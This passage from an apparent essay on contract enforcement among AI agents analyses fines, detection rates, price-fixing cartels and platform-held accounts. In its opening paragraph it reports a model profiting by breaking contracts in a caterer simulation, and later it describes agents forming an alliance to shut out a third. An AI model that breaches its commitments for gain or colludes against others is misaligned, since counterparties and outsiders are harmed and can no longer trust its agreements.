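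Profit alone is a misleading measure of how well an agent handles contracts. Sajja and colleagues also calculated earnings without the profits from weeks in which the agent broke its contract. Playing a caterer whose customers paid as long as it delivered, Claude Opus 5 earned an average of 53.9 dollars, more than the 49.0 earned by the program that kept its contracts, but only 41.1 without the profits from its breaches.

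Finally, the researcher should subtract the cost of enforcement from the gain. Cooperation raises the players' joint payoff by 2, but with a fine of 1.7 they have to deposit 3.4 between them. If tying up money costs 5 per cent of the amount, the deposits cost 0.17, leaving a net gain of 1.83. With all three problems, the deposits rise to 4.3 and the net gain falls to about 1.79. If monitoring also cost each player 0.9, they would do better without the contract.

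The same accounts can show which kind of enforcement to improve. If the enforcer caught 70 per cent of defectors instead of 60, the original fine of 1.5 would work and the players could lock up 0.4 less in total. That would save them only 0.02, so better monitoring would be worth little unless a player couldn't afford the larger deposit. Players with a δ of at least 1/2 could also sustain cooperation through repeated dealings and keep the whole gain of 2.

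### Agreements that harm outsiders

A contract that passes this test may still harm others, because it serves only the people or agents that sign it. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, the joint payoff is the sum of the rewards of the agents in the game, so it leaves out effects on anyone else.

Suppose the two players are rival sellers who cooperate by keeping their prices high and defect by cutting them. If both keep prices high, they earn 2 more in total than if both cut them, but their customers lose 3. If 60 per cent of price cuts are detected, a fine of 1.5 is too small to prevent them, so the sellers compete. A fine of 1.7 is large enough to keep prices high, which leaves sellers and customers worse off by 1 in total. A more reliable enforcer also makes it easier for the sellers to collude.

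Two of Hughes and colleagues' agents similarly used contracts to share the prize and shut out the third. Their contracts guaranteed actions rather than payments, but either kind can hold an alliance together. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartel members have to rely on trust or threats. A program that collects any agreed fine would enforce these agreements too, unless its designers added an exception.

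In theory, the customers could solve the problem by joining the negotiations. High prices would cost them 3 and gain the sellers only 2, so if the customers paid the sellers 2.5 to keep prices low, both sides would be better off than under the cartel. But the customers would be paying for competition they could have had for free if the sellers' agreement had been unenforceable. The payment would also give other sellers a reason to threaten to collude, and thousands of customers could rarely organize one.

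Researchers can at least measure the harm a contract does to people who never signed it by including these outsiders in their simulations and reporting how much they gain or lose. An enforcer could refuse contracts that harm outsiders, but it would have to predict that harm, which is much harder than checking whether a party has paid.

### When one platform holds every account

Supporters of side payments can reply that some markets come close to guaranteed enforcement. A platform that holds the agents' money can deduct fines from their balances and block withdrawals until a deal is complete. If the agents also do all their business on the platform, it can record every action. An experiment with guaranteed payments may then be a realistic model of simple digital transactions.

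The reply works best when the platform controls the accounts but not the agents. A developer that trains every agent can also guarantee payments, but it could instead train the agents to maximize their joint reward. It would need contracts only if that proved too difficult. A platform usually can't retrain its customers' agents, so payments may be its best way to influence them.

How close a platform comes to a full guarantee depends on what share of defections happen outside it. Suppose it detects every defection on the platform but none elsewhere. With a fine of 1.5 in the running example, selfish players cooperate if 30 per cent of defections would happen elsewhere, but not if 40 per cent would. The platform also can't collect more than an agent's balance or easily judge the quality of work such as research.

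A platform also has its own interests. If it earns a commission on every sale, higher prices may bring it more money, so it may have little reason to refuse to enforce a cartel among its sellers.
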